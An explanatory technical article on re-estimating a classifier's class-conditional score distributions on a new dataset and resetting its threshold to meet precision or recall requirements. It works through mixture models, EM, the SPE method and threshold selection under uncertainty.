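# Resetting a classifier's threshold on new data by re-estimating its score distributions

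## Why does a threshold that worked on one dataset fail on another?

A pedestrian detector is a program that marks the patches of a photograph that show a person. Like most classifiers, it computes a score for each patch and flags every patch whose score is above a threshold. The score is higher the more likely the patch is to show a pedestrian. Engineers choose the threshold on labeled data, in which people have marked the pedestrians by hand, so that the detector meets some requirement, such as at most one false alarm in five flags or nine in ten pedestrians found. Recalibration means adjusting how we interpret the scores, and so the threshold, for a new dataset without retraining the classifier.

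*A Lazy Man's Approach to Benchmarking* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2013) describes an urban planner who downloads a detector to count people in a city center. The research group behind the detector labeled thousands of examples and published good results, but it used vacation photographs, and the planner's images show city streets. To find out whether the published results still hold, the planner would have to label many images by hand, which is the work the detector was supposed to save. An earlier version of the paper, *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012), gives the example of a biologist using software to classify the behavior of fruit flies, where a small change in lighting might make the classifier useless.

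*Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues) tested sixteen detectors, as released, on several image collections. ChnFtrs, a detector trained on the INRIA collection, which is mostly holiday photos, missed 22% of pedestrians in INRIA's test photos. It missed 56% in the Caltech collection, which is video from a car driving through Los Angeles neighborhoods. HOG, an older detector with the same training data, missed 46% and 68%. These miss rates are averages over a range of false alarm rates, so they already allow for choosing a new threshold on each dataset. Part of the loss therefore occurs because the scores separate people from background less well on the street, and no threshold can recover that part. A threshold carried over unchanged from the holiday photos can do even worse.

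### Precision, recall and prevalence

If we knew the true label of every item in a dataset, we could plot one histogram of scores for the positives and another for the negatives. These are the class-conditional score distributions, p₁ and p₀ respectively. In a useful classifier, most of p₁ lies to the right of most of p₀, but the two nearly always overlap, and a threshold τ divides both.

Recall, R, is the share of truly positive items that score above the threshold τ, or the area under p₁ to the right of τ. Medical writers call it sensitivity. The false positive rate, F, is the share of truly negative items that score above τ, or the area under p₀ to the right of τ. Specificity is 1 − F. Neither R nor F depends on prevalence, π, the share of all items that are truly positive.

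Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and one minus precision is the false discovery rate. It combines the other three quantities. Out of N items, πN are positive and the classifier flags πRN of them; the remaining (1 − π)N are negative and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The same relation is easier to reason with as odds:

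precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [R / F]

The first factor on the right depends only on the dataset's mix of positives and negatives. The second depends on where the two score distributions lie relative to the threshold.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use twenty items to show how class balance affects precision. When ten items are positive and ten negative, their classifier flags six of the positives and four of the negatives, so precision is 0.6. When five are positive and fifteen negative, it flags three of the positives and six of the negatives. Precision drops to 0.33, although recall is still 0.6, the false positive rate is still 0.4, and accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is still 0.6.

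The drop in precision can be much larger on real data. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used a detector that looks for official economic announcements by finding sudden moves in stock-index futures prices. They had the official release dates, so they could check every flag. Precision was 1.00 on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement, and 0.91 on the first Fridays of each month, where prevalence was 82%. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, where only about 10% of candidates were real, precision was 0.183. If precision were a property of the detector, it should have been near 0.955, the average of the first two values. The formula above gives 0.177 for business days 6 to 16, using that pool's prevalence and recall and a false positive rate of 0.361.

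The detector is poor, flagging more than a third of all negatives, but the first two pools contained almost no negatives for it to flag. When nearly every example is positive, precision is close to 1 whatever the false positive rate, so high precision there is almost no evidence that the detector will work on a dataset where positives are rare. The study covers one detector and one financial instrument, but this effect follows from how precision is calculated and does not depend on either.

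### A worked example

In a simple example, a classifier's scores follow normal distributions on the source dataset, the labeled data used to set its threshold. Negatives have mean 0 and positives have mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. Prevalence is 10% and the threshold is 2. The threshold is one standard deviation below the positive mean, so recall is 0.84, and two standard deviations above the negative mean, so the false positive rate is 2.3%. Among 10,000 items, the classifier flags about 841 of the 1,000 positives and about 205 of the 9,000 negatives, so precision is 0.80.

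The owner then moves the classifier to a new dataset with few labels or none. Prevalence there is 2%, and the negatives score a little higher, with a mean of 0.5, while the positives' scores have not changed. At the same threshold of 2, the classifier now flags 168 of 200 positives and about 655 of 9,800 negatives, so precision falls from about 0.8 to 0.20.

| | Prevalence | Mean score of negatives | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
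|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 10% | 0 | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.80 |
| If only prevalence had changed | 2% | 0 | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.43 |
| If only the negatives had moved | 10% | 0.5 | 0.84 | 6.7% | 0.58 |
| New dataset | 2% | 0.5 | 0.84 | 6.7% | 0.20 |

The rarer positives lower the odds that an item above the threshold is positive by a factor of 5.4, and the shifted negatives lower them by a factor of 2.9, for a combined factor of about 16. The negatives shifted by only half a standard deviation, but the threshold sits in the thin tail of their distribution, so the shift nearly triples the area beyond it.

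Recall is unchanged only because the positives kept the same score distribution. If their mean had fallen from 3 to 2.5, recall would have dropped to 0.69, and the drop would not have been visible in the flagged items, because the missed positives are not among them. A change in prevalence or in the negatives' score distribution can break a precision requirement but not a recall requirement.

### What can change between datasets

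Two of the things that can change have already appeared, prevalence and the class-conditional score distributions. A third is the calibration curve, the function that gives, for each score s, the probability that an item with that score is positive. Bayes' rule ties the three together:

probability of positive at score s = πp₁(s) / (πp₁(s) + (1 − π)p₀(s))

In the example, an item with a score of exactly 2 is positive with probability 0.33 on the source dataset but 0.04 on the new one.

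*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) formally defines label shift and covariate shift, two ways that data can change between datasets. Under label shift, the prevalence of positives changes, but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes, but the probability that an item with given features is positive stays the same. Label shift suits cases where the label causes the features. For example, a disease produces a shadow on an X-ray, and an epidemic makes the disease more common without altering the shadow. Covariate shift suits cases where the features cause the label.

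Under label shift, the proportion of positives changes but the items within each class look the same as before, so each class's scores keep the same distribution. Recall and the false positive rate at any threshold therefore stay the same, and only precision and the calibration curve change. Under covariate shift, each item's probability of being positive stays the same, but the calibration curve can still change. Many different items can share one score, and if the mix among them changes, the share of positives at that score can change too. The calibration curve is sure to stay the same only if the score captures everything in the features that bears on the label.

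A threshold can fail on new data even when the calibration curve still holds. Precision is the average of the curve over the flagged items, so it depends on how their scores are distributed above the threshold. On the source curve in the example, a score of 2.1 means a probability of 0.40 and a score of 3 means 0.91. If the flagged items split evenly between those two scores, precision is 0.66. If four fifths of them score 2.1, it is 0.50.

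The new dataset in the example fits neither pattern, since the prevalence, the negatives' distribution and the calibration curve have all changed. The same can easily happen with real datasets, so Welinder and colleagues re-estimate both score distributions on the new data before moving the threshold.

Label shift alone can make a threshold fail. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained neural networks on 30 medical image classification tasks, then sampled the test images so that one class outnumbered another by up to ten to one. The sampling changed only the prevalence of each class, not the kind of images within it. The networks' predicted probabilities became less accurate as the imbalance grew, and on the 24 tasks with two classes, thresholds tuned on balanced development data were no longer the best. Without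 recalibration, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, differed from its development value by up to 0.46. Few researchers in the field seem to check for this. Of 53 publications that used the same image collections, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers often summarize a classifier by its AUC, or AUROC, which measures how well it ranks positives above negatives. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example's classifier has an AUC of 0.98 on the source dataset and 0.96 on the new one, which suggests that little has changed. If only prevalence had changed, the AUC would have stayed at exactly 0.98 while precision at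 the same threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.43.

A classifier can rank items well on a new dataset and still need a different threshold, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while a threshold is a fixed point on the score scale. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticizes the AUC for measuring only the order of the scores, not whether the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes.

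Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found the same gap in detectors that locate cars in laser scans of the road. Their system keeps a detection only if a measure of its uncertainty is below a threshold, so low uncertainty corresponds to a high score and a correct detection to a positive. They chose a threshold on one driving dataset, nuScenes, to keep the share of accepted detections that were wrong under 10%. They then applied it unchanged to another dataset, KITTI, which had its own separately trained detector. The uncertainty measure ranked detections better on KITTI, with an AUROC of 0.905 compared with 0.749 on nuScenes. But the threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes, because both correct and wrong detections tended to have lower uncertainty on KITTI.

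When the weather changed from clear to rain, the AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.856 against 0.844, but the wrong share per frame rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The evidence for both failures depends on counting every frame as an independent observation, even though neighboring frames show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to show that any transferred threshold had broken its limit.

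A poorly chosen threshold can also distort comparisons between classifiers. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that one model seemed to beat a baseline by 0.089 in F1 on a diabetes dataset when both used a threshold of 0.5. The lead vanished once the baseline's threshold was chosen on the source data.

Recalibration usually applies an increasing function to the scores, such as a rising calibration curve. This preserves the ranking of the items, so the AUC cannot change. If the function maps a score of 2 to a probability of 0.33, flagging every score above 2 flags the same items as flagging every probability above 0.33. But recalibration does change the probability attached to each score, and therefore the score threshold that a probability-based rule gives. In the example, the rule "flag whatever is more likely positive than not" puts the threshold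 at 2.23 on the source dataset and at 3.31 on the new one.

Recalibration is also limited because moving the threshold can only select among the pairs of precision and recall that the classifier's ranking makes available on a dataset. On the new dataset, a higher threshold restores a precision of 0.80, but the classifier then misses more than half of the positives.

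## How are the score distributions re-estimated from a new dataset?

The histogram of scores on a new dataset is the sum of two histograms, one for the positives and one for the negatives, but without labels we don't know which items are positive. Welinder and colleagues separate the two by assuming that each follows a standard kind of curve, such as a bell curve, and searching for the pair of curves that together best reproduce the whole histogram. They call the method semisupervised performance evaluation (SPE). "Semisupervised" means that it learns from many unlabeled items and a few labeled ones.

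### The mixture model and its likelihood

A mixture model treats each score as the outcome of two random draws. The first draw decides whether the item is positive, with probability π, the prevalence. The second draw takes a score from p₁ if the item is positive and from p₀ if it is negative. When we don't know the label, the density of a score s is therefore

p(s) = πp₁(s) + (1 − π)p₀(s)

Each curve has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. A mixture of two normal curves has five: the mixing weight π, the means μ₁ and μ₀, and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. θ stands for the full set of parameters.

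The likelihood of θ is the probability density that the model gives, with those parameters, to the data we actually observed. An unlabeled item contributes the factor p(s). An item that someone has labeled positive contributes πp₁(s), and one labeled negative contributes (1 − π)p₀(s). The likelihood is the product of all these factors:

L(θ) = ∏ over unlabeled items [πp₁(sᵢ) + (1 − π)p₀(sᵢ)] × ∏ over labeled positives πp₁(sᵢ) × ∏ over labeled negatives (1 − π)p₀(sᵢ)

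Multiplying the factors assumes that the items are independent, which neighboring video frames are not. It also assumes that nobody picked the labeled items because of their class. Adding ten known positives to the labeled set, for example, pushes up the estimate of π. Choosing items by their score does not bias the estimate this way if the model is right, because every factor already accounts for the score.

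The labels establish which curve belongs to the positives, since swapping the two curves, and π with 1 − π, leaves every unlabeled factor the same. They also help where the curves overlap, but a label adds almost nothing when an item's score already makes its class obvious. With 2,000 items and 20 labels, 1,980 of the factors come from unlabeled items, which is why the method needs so few labels if the assumed curves are right. If the curves are wrong, the unlabeled items bias the fit, and 20 labels are too few to correct it.

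SPE fits the new dataset directly, without using the source dataset's threshold, labels or score distributions. It therefore still applies when the prevalence, the positives' scores and the negatives' scores all change at once, as long as the new scores follow curves of the assumed kind. However, SPE has to estimate everything again even when only the prevalence has changed and the old score distributions are still correct.

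### Expectation-maximization

The usual way to find the θ with the highest likelihood is expectation-maximization, or EM, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977. We know neither the items' labels nor the two curves, so EM starts from a guess and alternates between two calculations. One uses Bayes' rule to compute each item's probability of being positive from the current curves. The other uses those probabilities in place of labels to re-estimate each class's mean and standard deviation.

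He and Jiang (2020), in *Semi-supervised Learning with the EM Algorithm*, write out the formulas for two normal classes with some labeled items. In the expectation step, each unlabeled item gets a probability rᵢ of being positive, which comes from the previous section's Bayes' rule formula with the current parameters. For a labeled item, rᵢ stays at 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the maximization step, each item counts toward the positives with weight rᵢ, and the parameters become weighted averages over all N items:

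- π = Σrᵢ / N
- μ₁ = Σrᵢsᵢ / Σrᵢ
- σ₁² = Σrᵢ(sᵢ − μ₁)² / Σrᵢ

The formulas for μ₀ and σ₀² are the same with 1 − rᵢ in place of rᵢ.

Suppose the scores are −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The 0 is labeled negative, the 3 is labeled positive, and the other four are unlabeled. The starting means are therefore μ₀ = 0 and μ₁ = 3. One item per class is too few to estimate a standard deviation, so both standard deviations start at 1. π starts at 0.5. The odds that an item with score s is positive are then e^(3s − 4.5), which gives the third column of this table.

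| Score | Label | Probability of being positive, starting parameters | Probability of being positive, updated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | none | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0 | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | none | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 | none | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 3 | positive | 1 | 1 |

The third column adds up to 2.05, so the six items count as 2.05 positives and 3.95 negatives, and the new prevalence is 2.05 / 6 = 0.34. The weighted sum of the scores is 4.84 for the positives and 1.16 for the negatives, so the means are μ₁ = 4.84 / 2.05 = 2.36 and μ₀ = 1.16 / 3.95 = 0.29. The same weights give standard deviations of 0.71 for the positives and 0.65 for the negatives.

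The log-likelihood has risen from −10.5 to −8.7. The last column shows the next expectation step, in which the doubtful item with score 1 looks more clearly negative and the one with score 2 more clearly positive. EM repeats the expectation and maximization steps until the parameters stop changing.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local peak, where θ is better than nearby values but worse than some distant one. Also, if one curve narrows onto a single unlabeled score, its density there grows without limit, and so does the likelihood, even though the fit is useless. He and Jiang, who used EM to map floods from aerial images, point out that random starting values can lead to poor results when the classes overlap, and that labeled items give a better start.

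Once EM has started, a small number of labels does little to help it. *On the Semi-supervised Expectation Maximization* (Sula and Zheng, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data and two equally common normal classes placed symmetrically around zero, labels multiply the error left after each round by 1 − γ, where γ is the labeled share of the data. Labels can therefore make EM converge where it would otherwise drift away from the true parameters. But with 20 labels among 2,000 items, the factor is 0.99, which is enough to stop only a very slow drift.

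### SPE's procedure

EM returns a single best θ. With few labels, other values of θ may fit the scores almost as well but imply a quite different precision, so SPE keeps a range of them. It uses Bayes' rule to give each θ a posterior probability proportional to its likelihood times its prior. The prior distribution describes how plausible each θ was before anyone saw the data.

Welinder and colleagues choose the prior to suit the type of curve. For a truncated normal curve, which is a normal curve cut off at a lower limit, they use a normal prior on the mean and a gamma prior on the standard deviation. For prevalence, they use a beta prior, a flexible distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. They recommend basing the prior on whatever the user knows about the data and the classifier. This could include information from the source dataset, though the method does not require it.

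The prior matters most when positives are very rare. Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues used the same likelihood for face recognition software in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*. Each item is a pair of photographs, and a positive is a pair showing the same person. Non-matching pairs vastly outnumber matching ones. The researchers often needed an informative prior on prevalence, one that rules out much of the range, and they set it from a preliminary estimate based on the scores.

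SPE then searches for the θ that maximizes the posterior. Welinder and colleagues use a general-purpose optimizer instead of EM and start it from several points to reduce the risk of ending at a local maximum.

The next step is to draw many values of θ from the posterior. The computer can calculate the posterior's height at any θ, up to a constant, but cannot draw from it directly. SPE therefore uses importance sampling: it draws from a simpler distribution q and corrects for the difference with weights. The distribution q is a normal distribution centered on the most probable θ. To set its width, the method fits a normal curve to the posterior along one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. Each draw θₘ then gets the weight

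wₘ = [posterior(θₘ) / q(θₘ)] / Σ over all draws [posterior(θ) / q(θ)]

Importance sampling gives a draw more weight where q is too low relative to the posterior and less where q is too high. Welinder and colleagues also tried two standard alternatives, Metropolis-Hastings and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which move through the parameter space step by step. Importance sampling worked well, needed less tuning and was much faster.

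It depends on a well-placed q. Welinder and colleagues found that the posterior near its peak looked much like a normal distribution on their datasets. If the posterior has a second peak far away, draws around the first will almost never land on it. If two parameters can offset each other, such as a higher prevalence and a lower mean for the positives, widths measured one parameter at a time are too narrow. A few draws then carry most of the weight, making the uncertainty bands unreliable.

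For each draw of θ, SPE next fills in the missing labels. It uses Bayes' rule to compute each unlabeled item's probability of being positive under that θ, then randomly labels the item positive with that probability. Labeled items keep their true labels. Each draw therefore produces a fully labeled copy of the dataset, so SPE can compute precision and recall at any threshold by counting. Plotting precision against recall over all thresholds gives each copy its own precision-recall curve. The estimate is the weighted average of these curves, and the uncertainty band is the range that holds 90% of the weight. SPE also uses the copies to compute the probability that a given threshold meets a requirement, and it picks thresholds based on that probability.

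### Performance on this sample and in the population

Welinder and colleagues fill in the labels because they want to know how the classifier does on the particular items in the dataset, which they call sample performance. The formulas in the previous section give precision and recall from θ alone, but only for the population, meaning an endless supply of items from the same source.

Recall in a dataset can differ greatly from recall in the population when positives are few. In the running example, 1,000 items from the new dataset would include 20 positives, or 2%. Population recall is 0.84 at a threshold of 2, but recall among these 20 positives can only be a multiple of 0.05. Even if we knew θ perfectly, there would be about a one in twelve chance that the classifier found 14 or fewer of them, which is a recall of 0.70 or less.

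Welinder and colleagues say that the difference between sample and population performance matters for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 items with few positives, say 10 to 100. It shows up mainly in the tails of the score distribution, where a single item's label can visibly shift the curve. Labeling every item gives the exact sample performance, but population performance remains uncertain because the dataset is only one draw from the population.

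The urban planner who wants to count the people in one fixed set of photographs needs sample performance, but someone who will keep using the same threshold on next month's photographs needs population performance. Using sample performance for that purpose understates the uncertainty.

### Choosing the curves

To find out which curves suit real scores, Welinder and colleagues took classifiers whose items were all labeled and separated the scores by class, which gave 78 class-conditional distributions. They rescaled each set of scores to lie between 0 and 1, fitted a range of standard families to a random 80% of the set, and ranked the families by the likelihood they gave to the other 20%. The candidates included the truncated normal, a truncated Student's t (similar to the normal but with thicker tails), the gamma, the lognormal and several skewed curves.

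The truncated normal was among the best three in 48 of the 78 cases, and the gamma in 53. At least one of the two was among the best three in every case. Welinder and colleagues concluded that both are good choices for most datasets.

The ranking is a weaker recommendation than it may appear, because a random ordering of the eight families would put each one in the top three about 29 times out of 78. A family can also reach the top three and still fit badly, since it is only compared with the others on the list. In the 14 cases that they print in full, the Fréchet distribution, which has a long right tail, came first five times, as often as the truncated normal. The runner-up's log likelihood was within 3% of the winner's in 13 of the 14. They add that for some sets of scores a blend of several curves would have fitted better than any single one.

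They suggest that a user who knows little about the classifier try different combinations for p₀ and p₁ and keep the one with the highest likelihood on all the scores, labeled and unlabeled. They report that this worked well in their experiments. But it rewards a good fit to the total histogram, and two curves can add up to the right total while dividing it wrongly between the classes.

A small error in the curve can matter a lot, because the positives are often hidden in the negatives' tail. In the running example's new dataset, with 10,000 items and 2% positives, the histogram has no second hump. About 130 items score between 2.75 and 3.25, near the positives' peak, and about 91 of them are negatives. The positives there appear only as an excess of about 40 items over what a normal tail predicts. If the negatives' real tail is somewhat thicker than a normal one, the model will count some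 of those negatives as positives, and its estimate of precision will be too high.

Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues ran into this problem with face recognition, where users care about false positive rates well below 1%. In *Supplemental Material for Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, they fitted five standard families (normal, gamma, lognormal, Weibull and logistic) to the scores of non-matching pairs from MORPH, a collection of face photographs. All five fitted poorly, and the logistic was generally the closest.

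They replaced these families with two-piece curves, which have a separate width on each side of the peak. With a peak at μ, a left width σ₁ and a right width σ₂, the density is

g(s) = 2/(σ₁ + σ₂) × f((s − μ)/σ₁) for s below μ
g(s) = 2/(σ₁ + σ₂) × f((s − μ)/σ₂) for s at or above μ

Here f is a symmetric curve such as Student's t, with an extra parameter for the thickness of its tails. When Chouldechova and colleagues fitted such curves to fully labeled pairs, the resulting error rates were close to the true ones, even at very low false positive rates.

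Even a good family of curves can fit poorly. Without labels, the method overestimated the share of matching pairs that the software missed on MORPH, and for some groups, such as Asian and Hispanic women, the best curve in the family lay outside the uncertainty band. On a second photo collection, adding up to 256 labeled pairs hardly changed the estimates for three of the four ethnic groups. For the fourth, whose match and non-match scores overlapped heavily, a small number of labels made the uncertainty interval much narrower. Whether the scores alone can determine a unique answer is a separate question that depends on what one assumes about the curves.

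### How accurate were SPE's estimates?

Welinder and colleagues tested SPE on fully labeled data, so they could hide most of the labels and compare the estimate with the truth. Some of the data came from published pedestrian detectors, including ChnFtrs, run on the Caltech and INRIA photo collections. The rest came from two datasets in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, one of handwritten digits and one named "sat," which they classified with a linear support vector machine and a logistic regression. Since SPE handles only two classes, they treated one category as positive and all the others as negative. Each dataset had between 800 and 2,000 items.

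The error is the area between the true and estimated precision-recall curves. The comparison method, called naive, estimates the curve from the labeled items alone.

With ten random labels on ChnFtrs's INRIA scores, SPE's estimated performance curve was already close to the true one. The fit used a gamma distribution for the negatives and a normal distribution for the positives. For the same detector on the Caltech images, the estimate was very close with 20 labels. The naive curves from five random samples of 20 labels varied widely, and most showed perfect performance.

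With few labels, a classifier can look perfect by chance. A random sample of 20 items from the running example's source dataset contains two positives on average. If it contains exactly two, there is about a 74% chance that both outscore all 18 negatives, which makes the curve perfect. The classifier's actual precision is 0.80 when its recall is 0.84. SPE avoids this mistake by using the scores of the unlabeled items, which show how far the two classes overlap.

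Welinder and colleagues repeated the comparison at 20 labels for every classifier and dataset, averaging over ten trials each. SPE had a significantly smaller error in almost all cases, and its estimates varied less from trial to trial.

They also chose one classifier to show the method failing, a logistic regression that separates the digit 8 from the other digits. Its scores do not follow the assumed curves well, so the estimate is biased. They write that SPE's error on this classifier is about the same as the naive method's, but also that SPE is still far better than the naive method for 100 labels, and they give no figures that would reconcile the two statements. This kind of bias is hard to remove with a few more labels because the unlabeled items dominate the likelihood.

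The evidence has other gaps. Welinder and colleagues show their results in charts, without a table of errors. They do not report how often the 90% bands contained the true curve, although they warn that strong assumptions about the model can lead to underestimating the errors. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the area between whole curves can hide poor estimates at the extremes, where a strict requirement puts the threshold.

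All of these detectors had appeared by 2011, and neural networks have since replaced them. The experiments show that two simple curves could describe the scores of that generation of classifiers, but not that the same curves suit newer ones, whose scores are often probabilities clustered near 0 or 1.

A more recent test suggests that they often don't. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) developed a successor to SPE that fits several classifiers at once. For comparison, they rebuilt SPE with truncated normal curves for both classes. They used five tasks: three predicting what happens to emergency patients, one detecting toxic comments, and one predicting whether a molecule inhibits a coronavirus. Each method estimated the classifiers' accuracy from 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled items. The table gives the average error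 in percentage points over 50 random splits of the data. Its last column is a version of their method that, like SPE, handles one classifier at a time.

| Task | 20 labels alone | SPE with truncated normal curves | One-classifier mixture with flexible curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical outcome (death or intensive care) | 5.2 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| Return to the emergency department | 5.1 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
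| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Coronavirus inhibition | 6.1 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| Toxic comments | 6.0 | 11.3 | 6.7 |

On all five tasks, the rebuilt SPE did worse than using the labeled items alone. Even with 100 labels, its error was 6.1 to 14.3 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.6 points for the labeled items alone.

The last column suggests that the problem is mostly the curves, and that using a mixture is sound. The version in that column also fits one mixture to labeled and unlabeled scores with EM, but it builds each curve by placing a small bump on every score, so the curve can take almost any shape. On four of the five tasks, it cut the error from using 20 labels alone by about half or more.

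The comparison is not clean, because the two versions also differ in other ways. Shanmugam and colleagues first stretch the probabilities onto an unbounded scale, which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1. They also use the classifiers' own probabilities as the starting guess for the labels, which brings in information from the source dataset that SPE does not use. Their implementation of SPE used the same family of distributions for both classes every time, whereas Welinder and colleagues would have tried several combinations and kept the most likely one. The unlabeled and labeled items also came from the same dataset, as in the original experiments.

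## How is a threshold chosen to meet a precision or recall requirement?

We can calculate recall, false positive rate and precision at any threshold from the fitted curves for the positives' and negatives' scores and an estimate of prevalence. To choose a threshold, we start from the required value and solve for the threshold that gives it. The easiest approach is to treat the fitted curves as exact at first, then allow for their errors.

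### From the requirement to the threshold

A recall requirement involves only the positives' distribution. Recall of at least r means that a share r of p₁ lies above the threshold. The highest threshold that allows this is the 1 − r quantile of p₁, the score that a share 1 − r of the positives fall below. If p₁ is a normal curve, this is

τ = μ₁ + σ₁ × Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. In the running example's new dataset, the positives have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A recall of 0.80 puts the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below their mean, at 2.16. Lower thresholds also meet the requirement but flag more negatives.

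A limit on the false positive rate works the same way with the negatives' distribution. To flag at most 1% of the negatives, we set the threshold at the 99% quantile of p₀, which is 2.83. Neither calculation uses prevalence.

A limit on the number of flags is even easier to meet. *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) notes that the threshold for flagging a fixed share of items is a quantile of all the scores. We can compute it from the new dataset's scores without labels or fitted curves.

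A precision requirement involves both distributions and prevalence. The first section's formula for the odds of precision, rearranged, shows that precision is at least P when

R / F ≥ [P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − π) / π]

The left side depends on the threshold, and the right side depends only on the requirement and the prevalence. For a precision of 0.80, the first factor on the right is 4. On the source dataset, where prevalence is 10%, the second factor is 9, so recall must be at least 36 times the false positive rate. The threshold of 2 gave a ratio of 37, which meets the requirement. On the new dataset, where prevalence is 2%, the second factor is 49, so the ratio must be at least 196, but the same threshold gives only 12.6.

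Normal curves have no simple formula for the threshold with a given ratio, so a computer searches for it:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.84 | 6.7% | 12.6 | 0.20 |
| 2.50 | 0.69 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.62% | 81 | 0.62 |
| 3.43 | 0.33 | 0.17% | 196 | 0.80 |
| 4.00 | 0.16 | 0.02% | 682 | 0.93 |

The threshold has to rise from 2 to about 3.43, and recall drops to 0.33. Out of 10,000 items, the classifier now flags about 17 negatives and 67 of the 200 positives.

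Not every use needs such high precision. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea about systems that warn when a patient is getting worse. The median physician asked for a precision of at least 28.5%. On the new dataset, that precision requires a ratio of only 19.5. A threshold of 2.26 provides this ratio, with a recall of 0.77.

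### When no threshold meets the requirement

Suppose a classifier must have both a precision and a recall of at least 0.80. On the new dataset, the threshold must be at least 3.43 to meet the precision requirement and at most 2.16 to meet the recall requirement, so no threshold meets both. At 2.16, the false positive rate is 4.9% and precision is only about 0.25.

Ratigan and colleagues plot each threshold as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its recall on the vertical axis. A precision requirement is a line from the origin with a slope equal to the required ratio, and only points on or above the line meet the requirement. With a slope of 196, even a classifier that finds every positive must keep its false positive rate at or below 1/196, or about 0.51%. They add a second line for capacity, because hospital staff can respond to only a limited number of alarms.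 The points that satisfy both constraints form a triangle or a quadrilateral, which gets smaller as positives become rarer or the required precision rises.

A requirement that looks achievable on one sample may be impossible to meet on another. *OTLP* (2024) describes a method that searches for the threshold with the best F1 score among those that meet the user's constraints. In one test, the constraints were precision of at least 0.98 and recall of at least 0.70. The method found a threshold of 0.64 that met both on the validation data, but no threshold met both on the test data.

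If no threshold works, the user can relax a requirement, find a classifier that separates the classes better, or send the doubtful items to a more accurate but more expensive judge. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, study the last option, called a cascade. The system flags items above an upper threshold, rejects items below a lower one, and sends the rest to the judge. In the running example, we can set the lower threshold at 2.16 to meet the recall requirement. If the judge makes no mistakes, the only false positives are the negatives above the upper threshold, and an upper threshold of about 3.15 keeps precision at 0.80. The judge then reviews about 510 of the 10,000 items.

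### The probability that the requirement holds

The threshold of 3.43 gives a precision of 0.80 if the fitted curves are exactly right. But the estimates can be off in either direction, so the true precision is about as likely to be below 0.80 as above it.

For example, suppose we know everything about the new dataset except the negatives' mean, which we estimate at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. At a threshold of 3.43, precision is 0.75 if the true mean is 0.6 and 0.85 if it is 0.4. This threshold meets the requirement if the true mean is 0.5 or less, which has a probability of one half. To meet the requirement with 95% probability, we need a threshold that still meets it when the mean is 0.66. That threshold is 3.69, which lowers recall from 0.33 to 0.25.

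Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed that the problem occurs even with fully labeled data. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, drawing negatives and positives from normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart. On each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the observed negatives exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds kept the actual false positive rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

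Welinder and colleagues deal with this by calculating, for every threshold, the probability that it meets the requirement. SPE's posterior draws produce many fully labeled copies of the dataset, each with a weight. If the requirement is a recall above r and a precision above P, the calculation for a threshold τ is

probability that τ meets the requirement = sum of the weights of the copies in which recall at τ exceeds r and precision at τ exceeds P

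The user then chooses a threshold where this probability is high enough. When precision is the only requirement, the natural choice is the lowest threshold where the probability reaches, say, 95%, since it has the highest recall of the thresholds that qualify.

It matters that precision and recall are checked together in each copy. If precision is high enough in 80% of the copies by weight and recall in 70%, both could be high enough in anywhere from 50% to 70% of them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 56%, which is correct only if the two conditions are independent. They usually aren't, because a copy in which the positives score higher tends to have better precision and recall at the same threshold.

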